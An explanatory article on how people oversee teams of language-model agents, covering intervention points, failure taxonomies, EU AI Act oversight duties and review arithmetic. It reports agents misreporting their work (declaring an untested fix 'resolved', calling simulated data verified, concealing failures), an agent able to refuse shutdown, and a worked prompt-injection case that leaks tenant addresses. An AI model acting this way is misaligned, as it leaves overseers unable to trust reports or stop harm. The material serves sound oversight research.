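# Human oversight of teams of language-model agents: where people should intervene and how intervention is evaluated

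## What an agent team is and what a human overseer does

An agent team is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves and exchange messages while they work on it. Each agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) inside a program that lets it search the web, run code, edit files or post to a website. A person usually sets the task and is responsible for the result, and may check, correct or stop the work along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behavior. This definition applies to both single agents and teams, but the person sees a much smaller share of a team's work. Researchers therefore study at which points the person should intervene and how to tell whether intervening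 helped.

### A team at work

Suppose a supervisor in a city statistics office wants to publish a short report on apartment rents, with one chart, on the office's website by the afternoon. The supervisor types the request to a lead agent (often called an "orchestrator"), which splits the job among four other agents.

| Agent | Job | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead agent | Divides the task, instructs the others, reports to the supervisor | Starting and messaging agents |
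| Researcher | Finds the median rent for last year and this year | Web search, web browser |
| Coder | Writes a program that computes the change and draws the chart | File editor, command line |
| Tester | Runs the program and checks what comes out | Command line |
| Publisher | Lays out the report and posts it | Project folder, website login |

The project folder also holds the office's own rent survey, with tenants' names and addresses. Nobody needs the survey for this report.

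A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs, such as the search terms for a web search. The surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next response, which may contain another tool call. The researcher might repeat this cycle a dozen times before it has its two figures.

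A message is text that one agent sends to another. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental team feature, off by default, in which every agent has a mailbox, a file that the other agents write to. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a new team member starts with the project's standing instructions and whatever the lead agent writes to it, but without the lead agent's earlier conversation with the user. So if the supervisor told the lead agent in passing to keep the tenant survey private, the publisher receives that instruction only if the lead agent passes it on.

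The trace is a record that a reviewer can read of the agents' messages, actions and, where the system records it, reasoning. *Tracing*, OpenAI's guide to its trace viewer, includes a small real case in which a lead agent and two helpers worked for 1 minute and 37 seconds. The trace holds 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, and five of those calls only started the helpers or waited for them. Together the three agents wrote about 2,700 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and took in about 250,000. Much of that input was presumably repeated, since a model rereads what came before each time it responds. Few supervisors would read the whole trace of five agents working for an afternoon.

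### What reaches the supervisor

By default, the supervisor sees the lead agent's summary. For the rent report, the lead agent might write three lines saying how much rents rose, that the program passed its tests, and where to find the report online.

The lead agent has not seen most of the work either. According to Anthropic's documentation for its developer kit, a helper's tool calls and their results stay with the helper, and only its final message goes back to the agent that started it. OpenAI's *Subagents*, on the company's coding agent Codex, recommends the same practice because test logs and exploratory notes clutter the main conversation, and the model becomes less reliable as the clutter grows. The designers withhold the detail on purpose to improve the work, but this means the human supervisor reads the lead agent's summary of its helpers' summaries.

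Anthropic acknowledges the cost. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the lead agent as an information bottleneck and warns that after several handoffs critical details often drop out. The warning rests on the company's experience with such systems and comes without measurements. Direct messages between helpers widen the gap further, because a note from the researcher to the coder need not pass through the lead agent at all. (Anthropic keeps the name "agent team" for groups whose members can work on at length and, in Claude Code, write to each other, as against helpers that return one result to the lead agent. In wider use the name covers both.)

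A Claude Code user can open any team member's transcript, write to that agent directly, interrupt it or stop it. But the supervisor has to decide to look and guess which of five transcripts is worth reading. The trace may also arrive too late, because OpenAI's system builds it after a cycle of work ends. A supervisor who wants to step in sooner has to follow the live feed of events.

The supervisor does receive approval prompts unasked, each requesting that a person allow one specific action before it runs. In Claude Code, prompts from all team members appear in the lead agent's window, where the user answers them. When a team member working in planning mode sends its finished plan to the lead agent for approval, the software approves it immediately, without review by the lead agent or a prompt to the user. The individual edits and commands that follow still go through the normal permission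 checks. A supervisor who later finds "plan approved" in the record could easily assume, wrongly, that someone had read the plan.

### Two failures: a wrong figure and a hidden instruction

Oversight of a team has two aims, which call for different kinds of attention. The first is credibility, which means that the team's results are right and that it reports honestly how it got them. The second is security, which means that something stops harmful actions, including any that an outsider has planted.

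The first example concerns credibility. The official table gives a median rent of 1,200 euros last year and 1,240 this year, a rise of about 3 percent. The researcher miscopies the second figure as 1,420 and sends it to the coder, whose program correctly calculates a rise of 18 percent from the numbers it was given. The tester checks that the program runs, that the chart matches the numbers in the file and that the percentage follows from them, and everything passes. The lead agent then reports that rents rose 18 percent and that all tests succeeded. The agents after the researcher made no mistakes of their own, and the statement about the tests is true, but it is also the part of the report most likely to reassure the supervisor.

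Multi-agent systems are prone to this kind of failure. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier work on breakdowns in which one agent fails to supply information that another needs, or fails to ask for information it needs itself. In the rent case, the coder could have asked for a link to the table. They also cite evidence of agents whose reports conceal failures, which is worse than the rent case because those reports are themselves false.

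The security failure starts when the researcher opens a web page containing a line in white type on a white background, invisible to a human visitor. The line says that any system posting a report based on the page should attach its full project folder. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads and meant to redirect it. Prompt injections work because the model receives both its orders and its reading material as text and can confuse the two. The researcher copies the line into its notes on sources. The lead agent forwards the notes to the publisher for the reference list, and the publisher uploads the folder, including the tenants' names and addresses, to the website. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review of trust and security in agent teams, compares the way an instruction passes between agents to a computer virus spreading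 through a network. The researcher could not have posted the folder itself because only the publisher had the website login, so the attack depended on the agents passing the instruction along.

A supervisor who knows the rental market or opens the official table would catch the wrong figure by reading the finished report carefully. Reading the report wouldn't reveal the problem in the second case, because it is in the attachment. A wrong percentage can be corrected after publication, but leaked addresses can't be recalled, so a person or an automated check has to prevent the leak before the publisher's last tool call.

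Protection against one failure may also do nothing to prevent the other. When one agent messages another in Claude Code, the system tells the recipient that the message does not come from the user, so a claim that the supervisor has already agreed does not count as consent. In one mode, an automated classifier also reviews each message between agents and can block delivery. These measures might catch the planted instruction, but they have no obvious way to catch a message that gives 1,420 for 1,240, because it looks like any other message.

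### Reviewing, correcting, overriding

People use "oversight" for several activities that have different effects. Reviewing means examining the work without changing it, as when the supervisor compares the rents in the researcher's notes with the official table. Correcting means fixing what is wrong or supplying what is missing and then letting the agents carry on. For instance, the supervisor tells the coder that the figure is 1,240 and has it run the program again. Overriding means replacing or cancelling the agents' decision, as when the supervisor withholds a report that the tester has passed and the lead agent has declared ready.

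A person can fail at any of these separately. Some supervisors review the work and miss the error. Others notice that 18 percent looks odd but let it stand because the tests passed. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A supervisor can also override wrongly by holding back a sound report, which is a false alarm.

The survey *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers both single agents and teams, similarly divides the human's role into giving information, giving feedback or corrections, and taking control. It also sorts feedback by whether it comes before, during or after the task. Before the task, the supervisor could name the official table as the only permitted source. This would prevent some errors with little effort, but the supervisor would have to know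 in advance what might go wrong. Feedback after the task can improve next month's report but not the one already online. Designers have the most choice over intervention points during the task, such as the handoff from researcher to coder or the moment before posting.

At each such point, the designer must also decide what happens if the supervisor does nothing. A person is in the loop when the agents wait for that person's decision. For example, the publisher shows an approval prompt before posting, and the report stays offline if the supervisor is at lunch. A person is on the loop when the agents continue while the person watches and can interrupt. In that case, the publisher posts at four o'clock unless the supervisor presses stop, so the report goes out even if the supervisor is at lunch. Waiting for approval causes delays and can leave a whole team of agents idle, while watching requires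 sustained attention, which people find hard to maintain. Many systems combine the two. A Claude Code user, for example, is in the loop for actions that trigger a prompt and, at best, on the loop for the rest.

Many authors use "human in the loop" more loosely than this, partly because the phrase has several origins. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who watches an automated system and must prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is a person who must authorize a consequential action, and writers on weapons also distinguish being in the loop from being on it. In machine learning, the phrase refers to people whose labels and corrections are used to train a model. The supervisor of the rent report may fill all three roles, since they are expected to notice the leak and asked to approve the posting, and a developer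 may later use their corrections for training. But someone who rates finished reports for a training set is in the loop in the machine-learning sense and has no power to stop a publication. Readers therefore learn little from a company's assurance that it keeps a human in the loop unless the company also says what that person sees and can halt.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

European law specifies this in more detail than most. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The team producing the rent report would probably not be in this category, but a similar team that gathered, scored and ranked job applications probably would.

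Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. The overseers must be in a position to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
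- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, the Article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A companion provision, *Article 26* (European Commission), requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

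These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

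Article 14 refers to "the system" and contains no separate rule for teams, which leaves some practical questions open, including how a person can stop a team. In Claude Code, team members finish their current request or tool call before they shut down. An agent may refuse a shutdown request from the lead agent and give a reason, although the user can also stop each agent directly. If the publisher's current tool call is the upload, a stop that takes effect after that call comes too late. How to monitor a team is also an open question, because much of its work is hidden from supervisors unless they look for it. Mitchell and colleagues object more generally that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. This is a position they argue for, and experiments with human supervisors can test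 it.

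## Theory: choosing where a person should intervene

Reading every message and tool call behind the rent report might take a supervisor as much work as writing it alone, so somebody has to pick a few places for a person to check. A place is worth picking if errors pass through it, if a person can recognize them there, and if the harm prevented outweighs the effort of checking. Researchers have learned where errors pass mostly by reading the traces of failed runs. Weighing harm against effort is simple arithmetic, but the numbers are hard to get.

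### How errors enter a team and spread

The best-known classification of these failures is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six expert annotators studied seven frameworks for building agent teams on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three groups. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, matches each group to a place where a person could check.

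| Group | Share of failures | Examples | Where a person could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 42% | An agent disobeys its task or role, repeats steps, or does not know when to stop | The task and role given to each agent |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input, or fails to ask for clarification | Handoffs between agents |
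| Verification | 21% | The team stops too early, skips a check, or checks wrongly | The criteria for calling the work complete |

These shares are rough. They come from the April 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, and the final version uses a larger collection of more than 1,600 traces. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that a language model labeled that collection, and that the high agreement between human annotators was measured on 15 traces labeled by three people. MAST covers only teams whose agents share a lead agent and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise only when the agents work for different people and keep private information from each other.

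MAST's labels describe symptoms rather than causes, which is a bigger limitation when choosing where a person should intervene. In the rent report, the coder failed to ask for clarification and the tester's check was incomplete. Both labels are correct, but neither points to the researcher's notes, where 1,240 became 1,420. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in real traces. The 44 failed runs they labelled "incorrect verification" had five different origins, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and 6 corrupted handoffs.

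Their own study tried to find where errors entered 95 failed runs of agent teams, mostly on questions that require web research. For each run, a copy of the model Claude read the whole trace and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, its route through the team, and any evidence against it. The median error entered 18 percent of the way through the run. The most common error, at 42 percent, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26 percent, an agent asserted a fact, a search result or a check that it had never obtained. A typical error then passed through five recorded steps, in which one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

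In 68 of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41, no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For instance, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a chain of forecasting agents, where the later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

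How far an error spreads depends partly on which agents exchange messages. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that inserted faults into the messages between agents over 29,000 runs. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53 percent of their tasks, because the correct information could arrive by another route, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3 percent. The rent team is a hierarchy whose work runs in a chain, so if the researcher sends a bad message, the correct information has no other route.

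Wang and colleagues also had the model judge which controls would have observed and reached each error.

| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agents did not use | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Written task contract (goal, limits, permissions, evidence required) | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
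| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |

Human review does badly in this table, but that is weak evidence against it. Nobody reran a team with any of these controls in place, and no human checked the model's annotations. The runs had no human supervisors, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. The sample therefore leaves out the cases where a veto before an irreversible action would be most valuable. The categories also overlap, since a person who reads the evidence that the agents ignored does the independent judge's job. The table does suggest that a person adds little by rereading what the agents already agree on.

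### The possible intervention points

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds agents, describes three common arrangements. The agent may ask a person before it acts, a person may review what it did before the work continues, or the agent may run freely and ask only when it encounters a risk such as sensitive data. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes writing human checkpoints into an application's design alongside its agents and tools. Separate software then enforces the pause, so it does not depend on the agent stopping itself. Across a whole task, a designer can choose from eight points where a person could intervene.

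When setting the goal, before any agent starts, the supervisor can check only their own instructions. They can still catch omissions, such as not naming the official rent table as the source or not ruling out the tenant survey. Adding a missing limit at this stage takes a sentence, but discovering the omission at the end may mean a complete rerun. In a team, though, the lead agent rewrites the goal for the others. In 10 of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, all from one system, the lead agent gave the others a garbled or substituted task, and the agents that did the work never received the original question. The supervisor could guard against this by reading the lead agent's instructions to the other agents, which are usually short.

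**Approving the plan.** A plan shows the intended steps, the sources and which agent gets which tool. The supervisor might notice that nobody will compare the figures with the official table, or that the publisher has access to a folder it does not need. The supervisor can't catch the miscopied rent at this stage because it hasn't happened yet. Rejecting a plan means rewriting a page. Fixing the same flaw later takes far more work, and returning the agents to an earlier state may not remove it. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated it.

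A supervisor who checks a handoff sees what one agent tells another and can compare it with the source. Catching the wrong rent takes the least work here, because the coder has not yet used it. The receiving agent may also treat a guess as fact. In a published trace that Wang and colleagues analyze, a team was repairing a fault in Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. One agent ran a test that needed a person to operate the chart by hand, so the test showed nothing. The agent nevertheless reported that the problem "has been resolved" and ended its report with a note that the output was just an example. The planning agent then declared the solution tested and ended the task. A reviewer at that handoff would have needed the record of the test, because the agent's report was misleading.

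**Approving an action.** An approval prompt shows one command and its details, such as the files the publisher is about to upload. A person can catch a wrong recipient, an unexpected attachment or a command that affects more than it should, if the prompt shows them. A list of files would reveal the tenants' addresses, but a prompt that only asks "Publish the report?" would not. A person is unlikely to catch the wrong rent at this point, because the upload looks the same whether the report's figures are right or wrong. Approval is the last useful point to intervene in an irreversible action. Software that returns an agent to an earlier state does not undo effects outside the system, and Wang and colleagues cite tests in which restored agents repeated payments they had already made.

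**Answering an escalation.** Escalation means the supervisor doesn't have to watch the agents, but it only happens if an agent or automated check notices a problem. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem. A person who answers an escalation by choosing the next step may therefore prolong the failure. They need to find the false belief and have the agents redo whatever depended on it.

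**Stopping or taking over** requires a person to notice trouble in the live feed. In a test of a single agent in a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor could have stopped it after a few repetitions and saved most of the 22 minutes this took, but someone would still have had to fix the renamed account. Taking over a team is harder, because other agents may be acting on the same false belief. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

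**Reviewing the result.** A supervisor who reads the finished report can spot the wrong rent and, for the first time, judge the parts together. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because components that work as designed can still combine into a failure. However, if an error entered 18 percent of the way through, the team may have to repeat much of the work after it, which makes up about four fifths of the run.

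An auditor who reads the trace after a run knows the consequences. The audit cannot prevent the harm, but it can show what to repair and which rule to change before the next run. The auditor may still blame the wrong component. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one team of agents, the model provider's content filter cut off the lead agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators had blamed an agent other than the lead agent for 21 of the 25, so an auditor who relied on their labels would have tried to fix an agent when the fault was in the program.

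### When a review pays

Each of these checks takes time and sometimes blocks sound work. Whether one is worthwhile depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the item under review is harmful
- *d*, the detection rate, or the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful item
- *L*, the loss that a catch prevents
- *c*, the cost of the review, including any delay
- *f*, the false-alarm rate, or the chance that the reviewer rejects a sound item
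- *R*, the cost of a wrong rejection.

A harmful item turns up with probability *p*, and the reviewer catches it with probability *d*, so the review prevents an average loss of *p·d·L*. It costs *c* every time. A sound item turns up with probability 1 − *p*, and the reviewer wrongly rejects it with probability *f*, which adds an average cost of (1 − *p*)·*f·R*. The review pays when

*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·R*.

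The numbers in this example are invented. One action in 100 is harmful (*p* = 0.01), and each harmful action would cost $10,000. A review costs $3, and the reviewer wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound actions, at a cost of $50 each. The right-hand side is then $3 + 0.99 × 0.02 × $50, or about $4. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of harmful actions prevents $60 of expected loss per review, for a net gain of about $56, while one who catches 5 percent prevents $5, for a net gain of about $1. Below a detection rate of about 4 percent, the review costs more than it saves.

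So a review can be nearly worthless even when the possible loss is large and the check is cheap. A company that knows only how many actions people approved can't tell whether it gains $56 or $1 per review, because that count doesn't include the detection rate, which has to come from experiments with human reviewers.

The rule also explains why no single intervention point is always best. Rejecting a sound plan by mistake does little harm (a low *R*), but many errors are not yet visible in a plan (a low *d*). A finished report is easier to judge, but catching an error then no longer saves the work already done, which reduces *L*. For the tenants' addresses, *L* falls to nearly zero once someone has copied them from the website, which is a strong reason to check before the upload, even if the reviewer is less reliable than an auditor with a full day to read the trace.

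The benefit of a second review depends on how often it misses the cases that the first one missed, a general point that Wang and colleagues make about combining checks. To extend the example with illustrative numbers, suppose the first reviewer catches 60 percent of the harmful actions, so that about 4 in 1,000 of the remaining actions are harmful. If a second reviewer also catches 60 percent of those, the second review gains about $20 per action. If the second reviewer looks at the same screen that fooled the first and catches only 5 percent, each second review loses about $2.

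They cite a study of automated approval monitors that supports this. Every attack that reliably fooled the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. At the same level of safety, requiring independent sources to agree blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule for counting the monitors' votes blocked 7.4 percent. For the rent report, opening the official table would be a better second check than asking another person to read the lead agent's summary.

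The arithmetic is least reliable for security. The chance that a researcher agent miscopies a number may be fairly stable, so past runs can help estimate it. But an attacker chooses when to attack and can design an action to look harmless, which changes both *p* and *d*. An average from months without attacks would therefore be misleading, though a designer can still use the rule by trying a range of values.

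### Why more checkpoints can catch less

The calculation so far assumes a fixed detection rate, but a person's attention is limited. Each new checkpoint takes time from the others, and requests from several agents may queue while the person deals with one. If reviewing more items lowers the detection rate enough, adding reviews reduces the number of harmful actions caught.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team takes 200 actions and 2 of them are harmful. A supervisor who reviews all 200 hurries and catches 10 percent of the harmful ones, which stops 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 harmful actions on average. Now suppose an automated screen selects 20 actions for review, including 80 percent of the harmful ones, or 1.6 on average. With more time for each action, the supervisor catches 60 percent of the harmful ones selected. This stops 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 harmful actions on average, nearly five times as many,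 with a tenth of the reviews.

Most of the benefit depends on how well the screen selects actions. If it picked 20 at random, only 0.2 would be harmful on average, and the careful supervisor would stop 0.12, fewer than by rushing through all the actions. To beat the full review, the screen has to send the supervisor at least a sixth of the harmful actions. The screen also misses 0.4 harmful actions on average, which the supervisor never sees and so cannot stop. In the rent example, a screen that looks only for dangerous commands might let the upload through, since posting files is the publisher's normal job.

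A designer can also reduce the number of decisions the supervisor has to make. If the publisher can't access the tenant survey, nobody needs to approve its use. A fixed rule can block uploads of any file that the plan does not name. The supervisor can then focus on questions that need judgment, such as whether an 18 percent rise in rents is believable.

### What the team should do when nobody answers

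When agents wait at a checkpoint for a person's decision, the person may be away. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) gave the most complete early answer to what should happen then. In adjustable autonomy, an agent changes how much it decides for itself, handing some decisions to a person and sometimes taking them back. The agents in the paper were not language models, but they worked as a team and served real users at a University of Southern California research institute for more than six months.

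In the Electric Elves system, each researcher had a software agent, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a presentation. An early version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, but once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues sat in a meeting room while one person's agent waited for that person to say whether they were coming.

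The developers then had Friday decide alone if the user did not reply within five minutes. This worked better until the system ran around the clock. After timeouts, one agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but without accounting for the inconvenience to everyone else.

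Scerri and colleagues concluded that the agents needed a sequence of moves planned in advance, which they called a transfer-of-control strategy. They write *H* for giving the decision to the human, *A* for letting the agent decide, and *D* for changing the team's arrangements to gain time, for example by delaying a meeting. The five-minute rule is *H(5)A*, meaning the agent asks the human, waits five minutes, then decides. Under *HDA*, the agent first asks the human, then postpones the joint activity, and decides only if there is still no answer. Under *ADH*, the agent decides if it can, and otherwise gains time and then asks the human.

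To compare strategies, they subtract the cost of waiting from the quality of the decision and average over the times at which an answer might arrive. For a strategy that asks a person and takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected value is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t)·[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T)·[Q_A(T) − W(T)].

P(t) describes how likely the person is to answer at time *t*. Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, including losses from mistakes, and W is the team's loss from waiting. The first part applies when the person answers in time, and the second applies when the person does not answer.

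Under this model, an agent should take a decision back once the expected cost of further waiting exceeds the advantage of a human decision over its own. Suppose the supervisor's decision is worth $100 more than the agent's and each hour of waiting costs $20. The agent should wait if an answer will take two hours on average, because the expected cost is $40, but should decide for itself if the average is ten hours, because the expected cost is then $200.

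It can be right for an agent to wait indefinitely for a person's answer. If the chance of an answer in the next hour and the harm from an hour's delay never change, the agent faces the same choice after five hours as at the start. Once it has chosen to wait, it has reason to take control back only if something changes, such as a deadline getting closer or evidence that the person has gone home.

A delay is worthwhile if it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the harm caused by arranging it. In one version of the model, a delay helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the person is about to reply anyway or is unlikely to reply at all. The best number of delays depends on the setting, and each further delay may annoy the team more than the last, as the 50 postponements show.

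The model also explains why the five-minute rule worked for some decisions and failed badly for others. Users replied in about five minutes on average at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. Letting the agent decide after five minutes is reasonable if its judgment is about as good as the user's, but a poor strategy if the user's judgment is ten times as valuable, as it might be for an important meeting. The final system chose its strategy according to the situation, and users could also forbid particular actions.

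For the rent report, this suggests different defaults for different questions. If the supervisor doesn't answer a question about the chart's colors, the coder can choose. If the publisher asks whether to post the report with its attachments and nobody answers, the report should stay offline. Meanwhile, the team could move the deadline, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or ask another authorized person. If an agent eventually has to decide, it can choose not to publish, because publishing the tenants' addresses could do far more harm than a late report.

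The model assumes that an agent can estimate how good its own decision would be and how much harm a mistake would cause. A language-model agent that has just read a planted instruction may get both estimates badly wrong. This is a reason to follow Luo and Leon-Garcia in enforcing the most important defaults in separate software, so that no agent can decide for itself not to wait.

### Relaxing oversight as evidence accumulates

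Current guidance takes a similar view of where people should decide. The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and governments. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents calls for human decisions at defined points, "calibrated to the risk, reversibility, and sensitivity of the action". Developers may relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, but should not grant autonomy by default. Where agents delegate to other agents, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep oversight coherent along the whole chain.

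This is a summary of expert opinion and industry practice, without a threshold for how much evidence is enough. Zhu and Cai propose a more demanding test they call justified delegation. An agent should be allowed a wider range of actions only if there is evidence that failures can be detected, recovery is safe, a person keeps effective control, the agent's authority has clear limits, and the sources of its information are recorded. They present this as a guide to judgment and have not tested it. Under this test, a good success rate alone would not justify letting the publisher post without approval. The office would also need evidence that someone would notice a bad upload and be able to respond.

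A system might earn autonomy in stages. In a hypothetical example, a single AI, rather than a team, prescribes treatment for a mild skin condition without a doctor's visit. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the AI issues it. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them, and after that audits a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from any one mistake.

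If the AI made a serious error in 3 percent of cases, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 patients without one, since 0.97^100 is about 0.05. So 100 cases with no serious errors found are reasonable evidence that the error rate is below about 3 percent, and 500 such cases would lower that limit to about 0.6 percent. Both figures assume that the physician notices every error. If the physician catches only half, a perfect record over 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of about 6 percent, and if the physician approves everything, the record will be perfect whatever the error rate.

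A track record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. If the office gives the publisher a new tool or replaces the model behind the researcher, the earlier runs become weaker evidence about the whole team. And 100 runs with correct rent reports would be little evidence of what happens when the researcher opens a page with a planted instruction, unless some of those runs had included such a page.

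## Research on earlier automation: how many machines one person can supervise, and for how long

The calculations so far took the supervisor's attention as given. Engineers have long studied how many machines one person can look after, and for how long, with people who supervise robots, drones and industrial plants. Very little of that research involved language models. Some of it applies to agents by simple arithmetic and some only by analogy, and researchers have recently begun to test a few parts directly.

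### Fan-out

A robot can work alone for a while before it gets stuck or drifts off course, and then a person has to set it right. While it works alone, the person is free to help other robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots that one person can run this way the fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again:

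fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose an agent works unattended for 10.5 minutes and then needs 1.5 minutes of attention. In those 10.5 minutes the supervisor can help 10.5/1.5 = 7 other agents, so the fan-out is 8.

Interacting with a robot takes longer than typing an instruction, because the person must first choose which robot to help, catch up on its situation, and decide what it should do. Choosing and catching up get harder as the number of robots grows, and Olsen and Goodrich suspected that catching up limits fan-out however capable the robots become. If looking after eight agents pushed the time per request from 1.5 to 2 minutes, fan-out would fall to about 6.

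Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the formula with races in which eight people each steered up to 18 simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets, with cash prizes for the fastest. With robots that stopped at every obstacle, a person kept 1.5 moving on average. The average was 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles and tried again, and 5.1 for robots that planned a route around what they could see. For the planning robots, it rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles and fell to 4.0 when a smaller display forced people to scroll. So no single number describes how many machines a person can supervise, even for one kind of task.

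The formula held only roughly. Interaction time is mostly thinking, which Olsen and Wood could not observe, so they calculated interaction time from the other quantities and checked whether it was the same for all three kinds of robot. It was in the first two competitions, but not when people could barely keep one robot going. Neglect times measured in advance, without a user, were far too high because people stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot.

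A bigger problem with applying fan-out to agents is that an agent can carry on at full speed after making a mistake, such as copying 1,240 as 1,420, whereas a stuck robot in these mazes stood still. For credibility, the neglect time that matters is the time until the agent's work goes wrong, but the supervisor usually sees only the time until it asks for something. Fan-out therefore measures how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be far more than the number whose work that person can check.

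### When requests arrive together

Fan-out also assumes that the machines need attention one at a time. In the example, each agent has a 12-minute cycle, so it raises 5 requests an hour, and eight agents raise 40. At 1.5 minutes each, these requests fill the hour exactly, but only if each one arrives just as the supervisor finishes the last. In practice, requests sometimes arrive together and have to wait, and the supervisor cannot recover the idle minutes between bursts.

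In the simplest queueing model, the average time from request to answer is 60 minutes divided by the supervisor's spare capacity in requests per hour. The supervisor can answer 40 requests an hour, and each agent raises 5. With six agents, the average time is 60/(40 − 30) = 6 minutes. A seventh agent doubles it to 60/(40 − 35) = 12 minutes. With eight agents there is no spare capacity, and the average backlog keeps growing for as long as the work continues.

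Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula to people who review AI output:

average wait before the review starts = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m.

Here ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that requests take up, *m* is the average time per request, and c² is the variance of that time divided by the square of its average. The 6 and 12 minutes above assume c² = 1 and include the review itself. If every request took exactly 1.5 minutes, c² would be 0 and the wait with six agents would be under 4 minutes. If nine requests in ten took half a minute and the tenth took ten and a half minutes, the average would still be 1.5 minutes, but c² would be 4 and the wait would be nearly 13 minutes. Approving agents' actions probably resembles this last case, since most prompts are routine and a few need investigation.

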